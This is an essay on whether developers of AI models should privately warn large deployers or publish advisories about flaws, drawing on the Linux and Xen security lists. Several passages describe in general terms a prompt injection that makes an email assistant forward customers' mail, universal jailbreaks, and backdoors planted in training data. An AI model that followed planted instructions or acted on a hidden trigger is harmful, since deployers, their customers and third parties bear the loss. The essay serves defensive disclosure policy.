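# Private early warning or public advisory for flaws in AI models

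## Private warnings, public advisories and kinds of model flaw

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a flaw in a computer system so that they can repair it or protect themselves. Software security has had organised disclosure for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which relays reports of flaws to the companies able to fix them, opened in 1988. Organisations that make artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same task. A model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, and many products can run on a single model, so a flaw in it can reach all of them. The developer is the organisation that trains or releases the model, and a deployer runs the model, or builds a product on it, for others to use. A developer that learns of a serious flaw can tell everyone at once or first warn a few large deployers in confidence.

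In a hypothetical case, a developer has released a language model that three cloud companies and 5,000 small firms deploy. The cloud companies run the model in their data centres and rent out access. Some of the small firms rent that access, while others have downloaded the model's weights (its trained parameters) and run it on their own machines. Many of the small firms sell an assistant that reads a customer's email and answers routine messages. One Monday, an outside researcher finds that certain wording in an incoming email makes the assistant forward the customer's other messages to a stranger. By Friday, the developer has confirmed the flaw. It has no fix, but it has a filter that catches most such emails before the model reads them.

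If the developer warns only the three cloud providers, only a few dozen people know the trick, and the largest deployers can install the filter quietly. But the firms with their own copies keep processing email without knowing about the flaw. If the developer publishes an advisory, all 5,000 firms can get the filter the same day, but anyone who wants to read other people's email can also learn the trick.

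### The stages of disclosure

*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, defines a disclosure as any act that first gives a party information about a vulnerability. A single flaw therefore goes through several disclosures, usually starting with the finder's report to whoever makes the product. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. Only 4% published everything immediately. The fix period is customarily 90 days, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026). Few people dispute that the developer should hear first, but it is harder to settle whom the developer should tell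 next.

A public advisory is an open notice that describes a flaw, who is affected and what to do. A pre-notification list is a closed group of organisations that learn of a flaw in confidence before the public; Linux distributions run such a list. The embargo is the period in which members must keep the flaw secret. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement with no legal force, which any member may leave at any time. An embargo needs a definite end date, a few days to a few months away, and is more likely to fail the more members it has and the longer it lasts.

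Suppose that the developer in the example considers a two-week embargo. The table follows the flaw under each method.

| Stage | Private warning first | Public advisory at once |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | On Monday only the researcher knows. | The same. |
| Report | By Friday the developer knows too. | The same. |
| Private warning | On Friday the three clouds learn of the flaw and receive the filter. The 5,000 firms and their customers know nothing. | The developer skips this stage. |
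| Public advisory | Two weeks later everyone can know, attackers included. | On Friday everyone can know, attackers included. |
| Mitigation | The clouds install the filter during the embargo, which also shields firms that rent from them. Firms with their own copies start two weeks later. | Clouds and firms all start on Friday, each at its own speed. |
| Attack | During the embargo an attacker needs a leak or has to find the flaw unaided. Afterwards the advisory is enough, but the clouds are ready. | From Friday the advisory is enough, and no deployer has a head start. |

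The table lists attack last for convenience, but an attack can come at any point, even before the researcher discovers the flaw. A flaw under embargo can become known in two ways. Someone entrusted with the information may disclose it (a leak), or someone else may find the same flaw without having heard of it (independent rediscovery). Once the secret is out, CERT/CC considers the embargo void and advises everyone involved to publish whatever guidance they have, even if it is unfinished.

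FIRST also describes a middle option. The developer could announce on Friday that a serious flaw affects email assistants and that details will follow on a given date, without hinting at how the attack works. Deployers could then have staff ready. Events in 2026 have made this riskier. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, began to receive attack probes about ten minutes after a security patch went up for public discussion. Willison and Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, both report that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of its subject. That case concerned open source code, but someone with a similar hint could probably also find a flaw in a model that anyone can query.

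### What an advisory gives to each side

An advisory has to contain enough detail for a deployer to recognise the flaw and act, but an attacker can use the same detail to find it. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* therefore describes the aim of disclosure as a balance between enabling defenders to act and helping attackers as little as possible.

The best-known measurement of how much attackers gain from disclosure is a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026). They searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But attackers who already knew of the flaws had been exploiting them in secret for 312 days on average. The sample is small and by design includes only flaws that were exploited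 in secret, so it cannot show how often undisclosed flaws stay unknown to attackers.

Defenders benefit from a disclosure only if they act on it. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that most exploitation begins within days, according to the security company Rapid7. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, covers a Moody's analysis which found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, so the gap between them is only indicative. The Rapid7 figure also depends heavily on how an analyst dates an attack. Where Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records place exploitation after disclosure, the median delay is 298 days, largely because public catalogues often list a flaw long after attacks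 on it began. Defenders are worst off when a flaw becomes public before a fix is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) includes 106 such flaws in Maven, a large repository of Java software, where the fixed release came out only after the flaw was entered in the US national database. Projects that relied on the faulty code then waited weeks to months for a fix they could install.

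An embargo protects less when others are likely to find the same flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a two-week embargo would be roughly 0.2%. The estimate covers software flaws from a period when people and conventional tools did the searching. Disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 as AI agents joined in, so the estimate may well be too low now. Lbath and colleagues nevertheless find no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack, while Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Both findings can be right, because the number of attacks can grow while the typical time from disclosure to attack stays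 the same.

### Four kinds of model flaw

The email trick is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, a weakness that someone can exploit. Models also go wrong in ways that "vulnerability" doesn't describe well. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, therefore uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a system's explicit or implicit policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malice. Whether a warning helps depends on whom the flaw harms and who can do something about it.

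A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Here the attacker is the user. If that user extracts instructions for making a poison, the victim is a third party who may never have heard of the model and could do nothing with an advisory. The developer can retrain the model, and either the developer or a cloud company can run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. A small firm suffers little direct harm and has less reason to hurry. The exact wording of a jailbreak therefore helps many attackers and few defenders, although customers and regulators may have good reason to know that one exists. People still post many jailbreaks on social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to confusion over where to report them.

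In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The email trick is an example. The deployer and its users bear the loss, and the deployer can limit what the model may read, send or delete. All 5,000 firms therefore have a motive and some means to act, but they lose that chance if the warning leaves them out.

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data or training process may plant hidden behaviour, so that the model acts normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, writes insecure code. The harm usually falls on the deployer and its users, who are unlikely to notice anything in ordinary use. Once they know, they can stop using the model, or block the phrase if someone has identified it. An embargo keeps the phrase from imitators, though the person who planted the behaviour already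 knows it.

Plain errors involve no attacker. If the model in the example regularly misread dates on European invoices, keeping the flaw secret would deny nobody an advantage, and each day of secrecy would lead to more wrong payments. The developer does need time to check that the pattern is real. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects models to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use. But a method for getting past the filter turns the error into a weakness that people can exploit.

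Several kinds of flaw also affect more than one model. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that if one system is susceptible, similar systems often are too. An advisory about one model may therefore help attackers exploit a rival's model whose developer has not been told of the flaw, because recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them by default. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) discusses one remedy, a coordination centre to which organisations subscribe by topic, so that a company receives every report that concerns its own models.

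### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and deployers send it requests over a network. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The model in the example is available both ways.

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes software that a company hosts from software that customers run themselves. A company can deploy a fix to its own service immediately without telling the public, but someone has to tell customers who run their own copies about a fix before they can install it. Likewise, a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user without issuing an advisory.

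Advisories are still useful for hosted models. Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot see which version they have and that nobody can reproduce a flaw after it is repaired. Without an advisory, a firm whose assistant forwarded a customer's mail the week before the repair would have no way to find out why. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guidance tells suppliers to avoid making repairs without any notice and to publish advisories on an open web page that requires no login.

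The three clouds complicate central control because the developer may have to give each of them a corrected model, which each must then put into service. In CERT/CC's experience, every extra step between whoever fixes the code and the system's owner lowers the chance of a timely fix. Even finding the deployers is hard. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. According to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, anyone who coordinates a warning among many parties will almost certainly either miss one or make those that are ready wait for the rest.

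Once a firm has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot alter or delete that copy. It can publish corrected weights and urge firms to switch, but it may not know which firms have copies. It cannot privately warn firms it doesn't know about, so firms with their own copies depend on the public advisory. Corrected weights are not enough to stop a jailbreak, even if every honest firm switches promptly, because an attacker can keep the old ones.

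### Three meanings of "unpatchable"

A patch is a change that removes a flaw. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it, as the email filter does. An unpatchable weakness is a flaw that no available change can remove from the copies already in use, so it can only be mitigated. The word "unpatchable" covers three situations, and delaying publication achieves something different in each.

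Sometimes a developer has corrected weights ready but cannot install them for the firms that downloaded the old ones. Physical devices present a similar difficulty, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) mentions some for which a repair may mean replacing the hardware. Once corrected weights exist, further secrecy keeps the firms with the old weights from replacing them.

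In other cases the fault lies in what the model has learned, and only retraining would help. Cattell and colleagues list retraining, a change of architecture and even a new definition of the model's purpose as possible repairs. An embargo could in principle last until the new model is ready, but that may take months, and long embargoes tend to fail. A hosted model can be unpatchable in this sense until the new model replaces it.

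In the third situation, mitigation works only partly and nobody knows of a complete fix. For example, CERT/CC published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps, were vulnerable to inputs crafted to mislead them. It could not say who to coordinate a fix with, because the inventors of the method did not run the affected systems and nobody had a list of the companies that did. An embargo in this situation cannot simply last until a patch is ready, so the developer has to choose the end date by some other measure, such as the day the filter is running on all three clouds.

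## The Linux distributions' list

Linux distributions have shared a pre-notification list since 2011, and its organisers publish the rules and the length of every embargo. One project develops the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Organisations such as Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu combine the kernel with other software to make distributions, which they supply to users. A kernel flaw usually affects nearly every distribution, and each one has to build and test its own update. The kernel project is therefore roughly like a model's developer, and the distributions are like deployers.

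In March 2011 Marcus Meissner, the moderator of an earlier list called vendor-sec, reported that an intruder had broken into its server and had probably been reading the embargoed mail. The intruder came back after the announcement and wrecked the machine, and vendor-sec closed. Openwall, a security project whose founder writes as Solar Designer, set up the linux-distros list to replace it. The new server encrypts each message separately for every subscriber.

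### The rules

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows embargoes of up to 14 days but recommends fewer than 7. One day is a reasonable minimum, though a few hours' notice may help in extreme cases. The list takes reports of medium- or high-severity flaws in open source software, which now includes AI tools such as LiteLLM. If a fix is already in a public code repository, Openwall normally treats the flaw as public and sends the reporter to oss-security, an open mailing list. It makes an exception for some kernel flaws whose public fix doesn't look like a security fix.

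Members may use what they learn only to get the flaw fixed for their users. They may not tell customers, or even colleagues elsewhere in the same company, and they may not ship the fix early without explaining it. Anyone who compared the update with the previous version could find the flaw while users of other distributions were still exposed. The only exception is that in rare, extreme cases a distribution may quietly protect those of its own servers that matter most to its users' security. A member that leaks information must tell the list and whoever reported the flaw at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread.

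The three cloud companies in the email example would have broken the linux-distros rules by installing the filter for their customers during the embargo, though they could have tested it. A list for model flaws could probably be more lenient, because outsiders can't take apart a filter on a cloud company's servers as they can a downloaded update.

To join the list, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation. This excludes companies that run Linux only for their own services, although the Xen project's list admits service operators. The distribution also needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of disclosure, since early notice is wasted on a distribution that takes much longer. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages must show that early notice would let it release fixes sooner. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing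 participant in oss-security from outside the applicant's organisation, must vouch for the applicant. Distributions apply on oss-security, as CloudLinux and CoreOS did, so outsiders can see who wants early access and why.

When the embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw. A reporter who shared an exploit with the list may leave it out of that post, but Openwall encourages publishing it 1 to 30 days later. It suggests matching the delay to the time someone else would need to write their own.

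### The embargoes of 2026

Openwall records when each report reached the private list and when it appeared on oss-security. From January to October 2026, the list received 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Reports doubled from 44 in the first seven months of 2025 to 91 in the same months of 2026, but the typical embargo hardly changed from the 2025 period's median of 7.01 days. The number of reports understates the number of flaws because one report can cover many. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, sent four reports about four flaws in March and one report about 24 flaws in October.

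Nine of the embargoes lasted longer than 15 days on paper. The table lists the five longest and the three shortest.

| Report | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| shim and GRUB2, which start a computer | 57.65 | The reporter asked for 90 days. The public post finally labelled the report "AI slop". |
| Kernel network encryption | 49.69 | The plan was to publish on 31 March, but the post came on 7 May. |
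| Kata Containers | 43.40 | The plan was to publish on 20 July, but the post came on 23 August. |
| BusyBox | 42.07 | The reporter withdrew the report. |
| GNU sed | 31.98 | The flaw was public elsewhere after 11 days. |
| Dirty Frag, in the kernel | 0.17 | Someone else published part of it on the first day. |
| Another kernel flaw | 0.14 | Participants moved publication from 20 May to "now". |
| rsync | 0.07 | The message announced a release that repaired earlier fixes. |

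Most of the long embargoes seem to have run over because nobody followed up, since the planned dates fell weeks before the posts. These delays raise the average to 8.62 days, so the median is a better measure of the typical embargo.

Participants ended the embargo earlier than planned in at least five of the 139 cases. Two were Dirty Frag and the other kernel flaw. The others concerned PHP, compromised certificates from the company eMudhra, and a set of basic Linux tools called uutils, whose flaw was already public. Nearly all the other embargoes ended on the planned date or later. But publication dates can't show whether someone read embargoed mail and kept quiet, as the vendor-sec intruder did.

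### Copy Fail

Two kernel flaws became public eight days apart in spring 2026. Each let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

The security company Theori found the first, Copy Fail, with help from its own AI tools, and reported it to the kernel's security team in March. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), Sam James of the Gentoo distribution reconstructs what the team knew and quotes Brian Pak, who speaks for the finders, as saying that the report included a fully working exploit. By 27 March, a message on a public kernel mailing list had mentioned the kind of exposure involved.

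The kernel developers fixed the flaw in versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. On 25 April the volunteers who enter kernel flaws in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities, scored its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The score did little to alert anyone, since the volunteers had scored 168 kernel flaws that day at between 7.1 and 9.8, by Solar Designer's count in the thread *CVE-2026-31431* (2026).

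Theori published a website and a working exploit on 29 April, though nobody had told the linux-distros list about the flaw. In *So copyfail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*, Will Dormann attributes the trouble to Theori contacting only the kernel developers, whose catalogue entry then went unnoticed among all the others.

Distributions that shipped one of the three corrected kernel versions had the fix before the exploit came out. But kernels older than 6.18 had no fix, as James pointed out that day in the *CVE-2026-31431* thread. These included older long-term versions that the kernel project maintains, so a distribution could take every update for its branch and still be exposed. The suggested mitigation was to disable the affected component, but this failed on a few common enterprise kernels because the component is built into them. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that CISA added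 Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May.

A week's notice could have given the distributions time to adapt the fix to older kernels. In a March message that Solar Designer quotes, the security company Qualys described how linux-distros members had used its advance warning of another kernel flaw to review and test the patches and prepare their updates.

### Dirty Frag

The second case, Dirty Frag, consisted of two related flaws. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported them to the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and also sent patches for both to the kernel's public networking list. Jeff Kaufman (2026) writes in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that this is standard procedure among networking developers, who fix the bug in public without drawing attention to it and tell only a closed group why it matters.

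Kim told the distributions about a week later, sending full details and an exploit to linux-distros at 15:01 UTC on 7 May and proposing a five-day embargo. The forum discussion *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* quotes Kim's timeline, which records an agreement that Kim would also publish Dirty Frag if a third party published the exploit during the embargo. Someone did so the same day, and Kim's full account appeared on oss-security at 18:59 UTC, just under four hours after the private warning.

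The distributions could do little in four hours. The Record's *Dirty Frag* lists where each of them stood by 8 May:

- AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations.
- Red Hat had issued an advisory and was speeding up its patches.
- SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux had acknowledged the problem and were still working on patches.

Some of those patches may have been partial. On the same day, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote in *Dirty Frag* (2026) that those releases now fixed the first flaw but that no released kernel fixed the second. Users could disable the affected parts of the kernel in the meantime, but this also disabled IPsec, which protects network traffic, and a distributed file system (iTnews, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). By 11 May, Microsoft was seeing a limited number of attacks that may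 have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Help Net Security.

The evidence points to independent rediscovery, with help from the public patch, although Help Net Security described the third party's publication as a leak. The third party, who uses the name SiCk, explained the sequence that evening in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026). A fix for one of the flaws had been added to a public code repository, and the security developer Brad Spengler had said publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, recognised what it repaired and built an exploit. SiCk reported no contact with anyone under the embargo and no knowledge of the planned date, and told iTnews that no AI was involved.

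SiCk has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the dates. The patches had been public for a week, whereas a leaker on linux-distros would have had less than four hours. James accepted the explanation and took it as a sign of how quickly people can now turn a fix into an exploit. SiCk vouched for only one of the exploits in circulation, so another could still have come from a leak.

The embargo had protected only the explanation of the fix, because the fix was already public. A developer that releases corrected model weights without describing the flaw takes a similar risk, though a change in billions of parameters is probably much harder to interpret than a change in a few lines of code.

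SiCk had published only one of the two flaws, but under the fallback agreement Kim then published a full account, which exposed the other before any kernel release fixed it. The distributions' maintainers had agreed to this, and an attacker could have worked from the second public patch as SiCk had worked from the first. Even so, an agreement to publish only what was already out might have preserved some of the five days for the second flaw.

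### Who should warn the distributions

After Copy Fail, Solar Designer asked the kernel team to alert linux-distros directly to the few flaws that matter most, about a week before full disclosure and never more than 14 days. The team had known of Copy Fail for weeks, and the catalogue scores had not singled it out. Kroah-Hartman refused, saying the kernel team may not notify anyone ahead of time because it would otherwise "have to tell everyone about everything". Kroah-Hartman said legal and government agencies had agreed to let the team operate only on that basis, but didn't name the agencies or the law, so outsiders can't judge how firm the constraint is.

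The disagreement also concerns the kernel team's role. The team finds the right developer, gets the bug fixed and merges the fix, and Kroah-Hartman considers its job done at that point. A separate group of volunteers assigns catalogue entries, and the two groups don't coordinate. James found this hard to accept, because the kernel team had received a working exploit and the exposure had already been mentioned on the public mailing list. Emily Shepherd, another participant, argued that the project's own team is nearly always better placed to coordinate a response than an outsider who happens to find a bug. Kroah-Hartman replied that reporters don't need to coordinate anything, and that contact with linux-distros "only causes more problems than it is worth".

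The Linux kernel's official instructions also discourage reporters from contacting linux-distros early. An earlier version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* strongly recommended that they "NEVER" do so before discussing the flaw with the kernel team. The current text tells them to wait until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The stated reason is that the two groups' time limits start at different moments. The kernel team may hold a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and prepare a large rollout. On linux-distros, the 14-day limit starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. A reporter who writes to both groups at the start may therefore have to publish before the kernel developers have finished.

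In the March message that praised the distributions' work, Qualys announced that, because of this mismatch, it would coordinate future kernel flaws with the kernel team alone. It seems to have relaxed this policy since, because Openwall's records include a Qualys advisory about a kernel flaw that reached linux-distros on 15 July and became public a week later.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about updates. Kroah-Hartman advises installing every new release, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which of the many fixes will matter for security. If all distributions did so, they'd have little need for a private warning. But many keep an older kernel for years because their customers want stability, and add only the fixes that seem important. They depend on someone to point those fixes out. Copy Fail partly supports Kroah-Hartman's advice, since the newest kernels were already safe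 when the exploit appeared, but the kernel project hadn't yet fixed its own older versions.

Some maintainers now omit security details from the public record as well. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, described removing unneeded details from the notes that accompany a fix, then merging the fix and issuing a release. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the distributions, which cannot read every change in every project and miss things without a warning. Kroah-Hartman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes the exchange.

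### Bugs found with AI

That thread began on 28 April, the day before Copy Fail became public. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the OpenStack cloud software, asked whether embargoes still made sense for flaws that researchers find with large language models (LLMs). Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find such a flaw too, and worried that AI services train on users' prompts, so a secret typed into one might surface in another user's answers. Greg Dahlman replied that training a new model takes far longer than a 14-day embargo, so a secret is unlikely to leak that way before the embargo ends. In Dahlman's view, as iTnews reports it, AI has greatly reduced the work of finding flaws without reducing the work of repairing them as much, and shorter embargoes won't change that.

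Other maintainers supported Stanley's first point from experience. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw during a single embargo. Kroah-Hartman saw the same thing happen with kernel flaws in the few days it takes to fix them. Stanley added that private handling could hardly cope with the number of reports.

On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads the kernel project, proposed a rule that security bugs found by AI be treated as public. Torvalds reasoned that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is not a secret, and that handling it privately only makes it harder to fix. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed almost entirely. The security team had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days. But Tarreau knew from using such tools that skill and luck also matter, and wanted to leave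 room for rare finds that others were unlikely to repeat.

The rule took effect later that month, and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* places it in the documentation for Linux 7.1. Anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should describe the bug openly but withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers it, until a maintainer asks for it in private. In his announcement of 17 May, reprinted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), Torvalds also complained that people on the private list were spending their time forwarding duplicates or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

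The published wording omits Tarreau's exception for unusual finds. That omission matters for a flaw like Copy Fail, which Theori found with its own tools rather than the standard ones Torvalds had in mind. Under the new rule, the report would still have gone to a public list in March. Copy Fail stayed secret until the day Theori chose, while Dirty Frag's secrecy ended early because of a person who used no AI. It is also unclear how much protection withholding a reproducer gives, since SiCk built an exploit from the fix alone.

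Those who want to keep embargoes doubt the evidence. ROI AI, a company that finds bugs with AI, reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack and wrote that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. It considers the claims about duplicates exaggerated. It also called OpenStack's decision to handle one of its serious reports in public negligent, and said it would not have reported the flaw had it known OpenStack would do this. The company sells this kind of work, and a dozen reports are weak evidence, but its last remark suggests that a project that publishes reports at once may receive fewer of them.

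An opponent of embargoes in the same thread argued that the risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on who finds it next. Another honest researcher would only send the project a duplicate report, but an attacker would start exploiting the flaw while the project was still keeping it secret.

The duplicates show that several people can find the same flaw at once, but not that every attacker knows it. Bilge and Dumitraş measured a jump in attacks after disclosure, which suggests that publication can still add many attackers to the few who found the flaw unaided. The maintainers also didn't say what share of AI-found flaws are reported more than once. Bugs that several people find with the same tools in the same week may be the easiest to find.

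Openwall's records allow a rough check of the older estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. The 139 embargoes add up to about 1,200 days, so that rate would produce about 0.2 rediscoveries. At least one flaw, Dirty Frag, was rediscovered, though the public patch helped a good deal. One or more of the other four embargoes that ended early may also have involved rediscovery. The true rate is probably higher than the older estimate, but far too low to suggest that embargoes of about a week usually fail. People chose these flaws as worth an embargo, so they may be harder to find than the flaws in the average AI-assisted report.

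Embargoes on kernel flaws have also continued under the new rule. Between 17 May and the end of October, linux-distros received 11 more kernel reports. Their embargoes lasted between two and seven days, and none ended more than a few hours early. Openwall doesn't record how many of those flaws came from AI tools.

The maintainers of BIND and Unbound, two DNS servers (programs that translate internet names into addresses), have made a similar compromise. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed both projects among those that seemed to share Stanley's doubts about embargoes, but both still warned linux-distros between one and just over two days before their security releases in July, September and October.

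## The Xen list and small hosting companies

Xen is an open source hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into many virtual machines, or guests, which a hosting company can rent to different customers. Only the hypervisor separates those customers, so a flaw in it can let one customer crash the server or read the other customers' data.

Xen's list has always admitted companies that only run the software, which the linux-distros list excludes, as well as companies that distribute it. That makes it the nearest precedent for a model developer that wants to warn its deployers. Under the project's first policy, set out in *Security vulnerability process* (2011), members normally received a fix two weeks before publication. Hosting companies, other large users and distributors could join, but as a rule of thumb they needed an installed base of at least 300,000 guests. The project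 considered other established organisations case by case if they had a mature process for handling security problems.

### The embargo on CVE-2012-0217

In April 2012 a researcher reported CVE-2012-0217, a flaw caused by the way Intel processors carry out one instruction. It affected several operating systems as well as Xen. Linux developers had fixed it in 2006, but the other projects hadn't noticed.

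Jackson (2012), in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, published the Xen security team's own timeline of the disclosure. The team warned the list on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. On 28 April a member asked for more time, and the team refused because its policy didn't provide for extending an embargo. The member then canvassed the rest of the list, exaggerated the support it had found, and pressured the employers of people on the security team. The team still refused. Thirteen hours before publication, the member turned to the discoverer's employer, and the discoverer asked for a delay. The team gave in because its policy let the discoverer control the date. The flaw became public on 12 June, eight weeks after the warning instead of the planned two.

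The timeline doesn't name the member. In Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, a blog post of personal views, Jackson blames large corporations and their "sclerotic update processes". Other members had been ready on time and were disappointed at having to hold back their fixes. Two days after the original date, the team received the first of several enquiries from people outside the list who had heard that something was wrong, which it regarded as evidence of leaks.

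The delay had one benefit. In May a member who was testing the fix found a separate fault in some AMD processors, and while investigating it the team realised that its patch was incomplete. The team sent members a simpler replacement on 24 May. If it had kept to its original date, everyone would have installed the incomplete patch. With more people looking at the patch, someone might have spotted the problem sooner, but attackers would have been studying it too.

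### The argument against a list

During the embargo, a public cloud provider asked to join the list, and the team judged it too small. In the discussion that followed, Thomas Goirand, who worked on Debian and ran a small hosting company, called the size threshold anti-competitive. He asked whether hosting companies outside the list could be "hacked and die" while the big ones stayed safe.

The objection rests on three premises:

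1. Early warning gives a company an advantage in both security and business.
2. Size is a poor reason for granting that advantage to some companies and denying it to others.
3. A list that anyone can join is no longer secret.

If all three hold, a list must be either unfair or nearly public.

Ian Campbell, another participant in the thread, explained why the advantage is greater for Xen than for Linux. A distribution on a private list can only prepare an update for its users. A hosting company can install the fix on its own servers and be safe before its competitors know about the flaw.

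The customer of a small host has as much to lose from a break-in as the customer of a large one. Alan Cox, a Linux developer, recalled that the Linux community had considered admitting service providers years earlier and decided against it, mainly because a fair policy was almost impossible to write. Companies grow and shrink, so someone would have to keep adding and removing them, and an excluded company might challenge the rules in court. Cox also expected that if an excluded host found a flaw, it would not report it to a list that would warn its rivals first. Instead, it would fix the flaw privately with its friends and then publish without notice.

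The third premise comes from *Security discussion* (George Dunlap, 2012), a summary of the options written for the project. Dunlap thought a list open to everyone might be hardly more secure than a quiet public release, and argued elsewhere in the discussion that the project would have to assume some members were attackers.

Campbell concluded that Xen should have no list. Only people needed to produce the fix would know of a flaw, and the project would publish as soon as it had tested the fix, ideally within a couple of weeks of the report. Campbell didn't expect this to add much risk, because attackers who already knew of the flaw would learn nothing new, and the rest would have little reason to develop an exploit for a flaw that everyone was fixing.

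That last step is the weakest part of the case. Bilge and Dumitraş found later that year that attacks can multiply after disclosure. Many organisations take months to install a fix, which leaves an attacker plenty of time. Matt Wilson of Amazon replied that the project had to assume that attackers would use any opportunity, even one lasting only minutes.

### Three replies

Wilson accepted that no arrangement would seem fair to everyone and proposed choosing the one that improved security for the most users. On this view, large hosts deserve early warning because each protects many users.

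Dunlap suggested measuring this by multiplying each day's chance of an attack by the number of people affected, then adding up the results. Suppose that all hosts together run 100,000 guests, hosts on the list run 60,000 of them, and every host needs three days to install a fix. Let *q* be the daily chance of an attack on one guest while the flaw is secret, and *p* the daily chance after publication.

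- Immediate publication leaves all 100,000 guests exposed for three days, for a total of 300,000*p*.
- With a 14-day embargo, guests on listed hosts face three days of the lower risk, or 180,000*q*. The other 40,000 guests face 14 days at *q* and then three at *p*, which comes to 560,000*q* + 120,000*p*.

The embargo gives the lower total if *p* is more than about four times *q*. If the listed hosts run only 10,000 guests, *p* must be more than 43 times *q*. Wilson's reply is therefore stronger if the list covers more of the world's Xen use. Dunlap and Campbell both believed that most of it was outside the list, though neither had figures. Attacks may well increase more than 43-fold after some disclosures. But however many guests the list covers, those outside it face 14 extra days of secret exposure, even when the total is lower. The small hosts were complaining about this added exposure,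 which a count of the people protected doesn't address.

Another reply is that a project can choose members by objective criteria instead of size. Stefano Stabellini, a Xen developer, pointed out that linux-distros had both Oracle and the tiny non-profit Frugalware as members. A project can ask whether an applicant is a genuine business with a security contact. This admits small firms without admitting everyone, which undermines the second premise.

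Small firms can also get protection through their suppliers. If a host gets Xen from Debian or Citrix, and that supplier is on the list, a tested update can be ready for the host on publication day. Dunlap thought the list could include every software supplier because there were few of them. However, the small host would only start installing the update on publication day, when a listed competitor would already have finished. Stabellini noted that giving the host the update earlier would be awkward because Debian would have to offer packages to some users while hiding them from others. Jan Beulich, a Xen developer at SUSE, preferred to remove the competitor's advantage by letting nobody install fixes during an embargo.

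### Admitting hosts of any size

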